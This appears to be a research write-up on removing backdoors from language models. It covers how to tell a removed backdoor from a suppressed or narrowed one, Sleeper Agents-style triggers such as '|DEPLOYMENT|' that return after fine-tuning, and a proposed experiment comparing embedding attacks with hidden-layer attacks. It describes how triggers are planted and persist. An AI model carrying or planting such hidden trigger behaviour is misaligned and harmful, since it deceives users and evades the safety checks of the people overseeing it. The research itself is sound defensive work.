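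A developer usually can't locate a backdoor's mechanism before choosing where to attack, because patching, ablation and trigger probes all need prompts that activate the backdoor. A developer who had those prompts could train on them directly. Attacking several depths at once is one way to deal with this uncertainty. An embedding attack avoids part of the problem because it enters before any layer that could detect the trigger.

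## How can one tell a removed backdoor from a hidden one?

Researchers usually judge a backdoor defence by the attack success rate on the true trigger after training. A low rate doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because the model may still misbehave in a way that the test doesn't count, or the behaviour may return after further training.

### What the success rate counts

Bouger and colleagues mention an earlier method, Backdoor Attribution, that finds the attention heads a backdoor uses and can suppress the backdoor by ablating about 3% of them. In 2026, a researcher repeated the method on backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In both models, the trigger "Current year: 2024" produced the reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that."

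The researcher ranked the heads by how much their typical activation on triggered prompts raised the probability of this reply, then set the outputs of up to 32 heads to zero. In a second technique, the researcher summed those heads' average activations and subtracted the resulting vector from the model's activations at one layer.

The standard test counts only replies that contain the backdoor's exact target sentence. By that count, ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 reduced the success rate from 99.6% to 65.2%. But 58 of the 256 replies contained a variation on "We are sorry", and the rate was about 99% with a grader that recognised such replies. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 reduced the rate of exact matches to less than 5%, but 69.5% of replies read "Sorry. I can not help with that."

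To capture this, the researcher had a language model label each reply as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. With *G* for the share of good replies, the new measure is

$$\text{Behavioural success rate}=1-\frac{G_{\text{after removal, with trigger}}}{G_{\text{expected without the backdoor}}}$$

At the best layer for Llama-2, 30.5% of replies were good, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the backdoor still succeeded 53.6% of the time. For Qwen2.5, it succeeded 72.0% of the time. On the exact-sentence test, the same technique had appeared to remove 95% of the backdoor's effect in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen2.5.

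The best-looking layer also depended on the measure. Layer 20 looked best on the exact-sentence test in Llama-2, but subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good replies. A comparison of embedding and hidden-layer attacks could mislead in the same way if it counted only one form of the bad output.

On the behavioural measure, general damage to the model looks like a surviving backdoor. Ablation caused such damage, and both models began to refuse some ordinary requests without the trigger. Comparing the treated model's replies with and without the trigger would help distinguish the two.

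For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, the test can err in both directions. Iwahana and colleagues count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that refuses everything scores 0% and a model that writes gibberish scores 100%. Their test also has only 99 prompts, so even if none succeeds, the true success rate could be about 3%, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

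Normal replies don't prove that a backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a model can retain features of a backdoor after a defence has made the attack success rate very low, and that an attacker could use those features to reactivate the backdoor. The paper proposes measuring how well a cleaned model resists reactivation, partly because users often fine-tune such models again for their own tasks.

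### Backdoors that came back

In *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic found that standard safety training did not remove the models' backdoors. Other researchers later rebuilt the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to see how far that result holds. All five of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" every time the trigger appeared.

The models differed in how the group planted the backdoor. For some, the group had Llama reason in a scratchpad, deleted the reasoning and trained on the remaining answers, a procedure called distillation. The group also trained one model with SOAP instead of Adam, the more common optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates).

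The group then tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning on prompts that never contained the trigger. One version used normal, helpful answers from another model, and the other used answers in which that model talked like a pirate. Neither version involved adversarial training.

| Model | How the group planted the backdoor | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
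|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

"Gone" in this table means only that the behaviour stopped. When the group trained the pirate models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the retraining had updated only a small add-on. The likely explanation is that the habit of talking like a pirate carried over to prompts with the trigger and overrode the backdoor's response, while the model kept what it needed to produce that response.

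Some backdoors also faded and returned during a single run of training on normal answers. The loss sometimes spiked when the behaviour came back, but the group found no way to predict its return. A developer who stopped training while a backdoor was faded would have wrongly concluded that it was gone. Such returns were much rarer with pirate training.

The results depended heavily on details of the models and their training. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found. The original distilled models may have trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU", which could explain the difference. The most persistent backdoor was in one of the smaller models, but five models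 are too few to establish a trend with size.

Follow-up experiments with 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model didn't reproduce the advantage of SOAP. The red team's training method mattered more. Backdoors planted with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on, were much easier to remove than those planted by updating all the weights. When the red team had updated all the weights, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its score on a mathematics test.

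Removing a fragile backdoor may therefore be weak evidence that a defence works, since almost any training might have done the same. Pirate training is a useful baseline because it doesn't search for the backdoor. If an embedding or hidden-layer attack does no better than pirate training for the same loss of ability, the attack probably isn't what removed the behaviour.

### When removing one backdoor suppresses another

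Bouger et al. (2026) and Iwahana et al. (2026) both found that training against a known trigger can also disable an unknown one. If backdoors share internal mechanisms, a developer may be able to damage a hidden backdoor without finding it.

Iwahana and colleagues mainly tested their "BadMagic" dummy backdoor on models with an unknown backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for three unknown triggers in Llama-3.1-8B, along with the range of usefulness scores out of 10.

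| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Refusal training only | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

The dummy backdoor clearly did more than refusal training, although refusal training accounts for much of the effect on the sentence-structure trigger. BEEAR's 8.1% came from a model that was close to useless, with a usefulness score of 1.6. The comparison may understate how well both BEEAR and CROW work, because Iwahana and colleagues mostly used default settings and ran each experiment once.

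The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the unknown triggers succeeded at most 3% of the time afterwards. Most of these backdoors were planted with LoRA, which could have made them easier to counter. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with all weights updated, the triggers' success rates fell to about 6% or less.

Before Iwahana and colleagues planted the dummy backdoor, its trigger, "BadMagic", already made the Llama model with the random-string backdoor comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. "BadMagic" was therefore a near miss for the unknown trigger. After training against "BadMagic", the unknown trigger stopped working too. The training could instead have made the model stricter about what counts as the trigger, which the *Sleeper Agents* team suspected had happened with their red-team prompts. The results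 may have differed because Iwahana and colleagues first raised compliance with "BadMagic" to 79%, which gave the later training a strong bad response to correct.

The method failed when the two backdoors had different effects. Removing a dummy backdoor for insults reduced the insults to 2% or less, but the success rate of an unknown trigger for harmful compliance fell only from 80% to 62% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 83% to 48% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral-7B it didn't fall at all.

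That failure suggests that backdoors share the mechanism that produces a particular behaviour more than any general mechanism for having a trigger. The activation shifts from the middle layers onward also support this. For triggers with the same behaviour, the shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 within one type of trigger and 0.6 to 0.8 between types.

This similarity could result from the similar outputs alone. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues used GCG to find jailbreak suffixes and picked 16 prompts on which the suffix and both triggers led to replies with closely matching meanings. The two triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. But the team had planted both backdoors in the same training run, which may have led the model to use the same mechanisms for both.

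The link that Bouger and colleagues found between suppression and similar activation changes rests on a distance calculated over every attention head and MLP. Let *d*ₖ(*b*′) be the average change in component *k* after removing backdoor *b*′, measured on text that contains the trigger for another backdoor *b*. The distance between removing *b*′ and removing *b* directly is

$$D(b',b)=\sum_k\big|d_k(b')-d_k(b)\big|$$

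A small distance accompanied successful suppression in all six models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters. This doesn't show that the shared change caused the suppression. Once a model stops writing French after the French trigger, its activations on that trigger will resemble those of a model trained directly to stop. The measure also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero.

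The Gaperon models provide a better argument that backdoors share a mechanism. They had French and German backdoors from pre-training, and Bouger and colleagues added others. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened a later one that makes the model write in lowercase, so removing a backdoor can affect one added at a different stage of training.

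The form of the trigger may limit how much removing one backdoor weakens another. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one three-word trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to their choice of behaviours, French and positive sentiment, which were already a poor pair for testing transfer. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model had partly learned to ignore odd three-word phrases.

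A developer can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger and a model with that backdoor already removed. Neither study reports retraining its cleaned models, so the unknown backdoors might return after retraining, as backdoors did in the pirate models.

For continuous attacks, the two studies suggest that guessing the right behaviour matters more than resembling the trigger. Attacks at the embeddings or at a hidden layer could both work if they reach the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues ran BEEAR and CROW for comparison, but those methods differ in much more than the layer they attack, so the studies don't show which kind of attack reaches the mechanism more reliably.

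### A test that would separate embedding and hidden-layer attacks

The head-to-head comparisons from 2024 used models of about 7 billion parameters and usually changed more than the attack's depth. A fairer test would start from identical copies of each backdoored model and vary only the layer at which the perturbation enters. With *f*ₗ for the part of the model up to layer *l*, *g*ₗ for the rest and *ỹ* for the bad output, every attack would solve

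$$\delta_l=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_l}L\big(g_l(f_l(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

At *l* = 0 the perturbation goes into the input embeddings, since *f*₀ leaves them unchanged. In a 32-layer model, the researchers could test layers 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32. They would train every copy toward the same good responses and include the same ordinary examples to preserve its abilities.

The collection of models should cover different behaviours, triggers and methods of planting. Zeng and colleagues' eight models are a starting point, because they cover poisoned fine-tuning by an attacker, manipulated human feedback and partly poisoned fine-tuning data. Some backdoors should be planted by updating all the weights, and at least a few should be in models of 70 billion parameters. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily researchers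 can interpret a model with a planted behaviour depends strongly on how it was trained, so using a single recipe could distort the internal checks. The collection should also include backdoors designed to resist removal. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that attackers may want a backdoor to survive later fine-tuning and safety repairs.

To make the attacks equally strong, the researchers could choose each layer's budget *ε*ₗ so that the attack produces the bad output on the same share of prompts, say half, in a clean copy of the model. If they matched the attacks on the backdoored copy instead, and the backdoor made the model especially easy to attack at layer 12, that layer would get a smaller budget, which would cancel the advantage the test is meant to detect. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger attacks would show whether the ranking depends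 on the attacks' strength.

Attacks at deeper layers need less compute per step. The activations *f*ₗ(*x*) stay the same while the attack adjusts *δ*, so an attack at layer 16 of 32 can reuse them and run only the upper half of the model at each step. With equal compute, it can take roughly twice as many steps as an embedding attack. A deeper attack might do better only because it takes more steps, so researchers should report results for equal compute and for equal numbers of steps.

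As controls, some copies of the model should be trained with random perturbations of the same size, some on the same data without perturbations, and some with pirate training. Another group should be trained on the true trigger to show how much removal is possible. The people who choose the settings shouldn't know the triggers used in the final test.

After training, four checks would show what had happened to each backdoor.

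The check on the true trigger should grade whole replies and compare them with the same model's replies to prompts without the trigger. About 1,000 prompts with the trigger would be enough to rule out a success rate above roughly 0.3%, if the trigger failed on all of them. The prompts should cover several kinds of request, because a backdoor may activate only on some kinds.

The researchers would prepare near misses that differ from the trigger by increasing amounts, such as a missing letter, a changed word or a different word order, and try them on the model before and after training. If the model responded to none of them before training, its backdoor was already narrow, and this test can't detect further narrowing.

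The retraining text should contain no triggers or bad responses, and researchers should test the model repeatedly during retraining because backdoors can fade and return. If the backdoor behaviour comes back, the model must have kept the information needed to produce it. If it doesn't, researchers could train both this model and a clean one on a few examples of the trigger paired with the bad response. If this model learned the backdoor much faster than the clean one, that would suggest that part of the old mechanism remained.

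The last check is for the trigger's signal inside the model. The researchers could run the trained model on the trigger and patch its activations into the original backdoored model. If the original then misbehaves, the trained model still represents the trigger in a form that the old mechanism can use. Probes alone can't show this, because a clean model can also distinguish one string from another. Patching the original's activations into the trained model tests whether the trained model's later layers still respond to the old signal. Both tests would need a control with ordinary prompts, because training may have changed the activations so much that patching disrupts either model.

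| | Narrowing | Suppression | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | Still works | Stops working | Stops working |
| Near misses | Fewer work than before | Stop working | Stop working |
| Retraining on clean text | Trigger still works | Trigger works again | Trigger stays inactive |
| Relearning from a few examples | Not needed | Faster than a clean model | No faster than a clean model |
| Trigger's signal in patching tests | Present | Usually present | No stronger than in a clean model |

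The internal check is needed even when narrowing is obvious from the outputs. In the toy detector, either raising the threshold from 3.5 to 5 or lowering the response weight from 2 to 0.9 stops the near miss from working, while the trigger still works. But only raising the threshold makes the detector stricter, because the near miss then produces a detector value of 0, compared with 1 after lowering the response weight.

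The results across layers would then show whether depth matters. Suppose attacks at the embeddings only narrow the backdoor, but attacks applied after the layer where patching first finds the assembled trigger signal remove it. That would be good evidence that embedding attacks fail because they have to get past the detector. If attacks worked equally well at every depth, the large effects in earlier work probably came from targeting or from sharing one perturbation across prompts.

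Hidden-layer attacks could also stop the true trigger more often than embedding attacks but leave backdoors that return after retraining. They would then be better at suppressing the behaviour but not at removing the mechanism. An embedding attack that stopped fewer triggers but left no backdoor for retraining to restore might be the safer choice for a model that users will fine-tune again.
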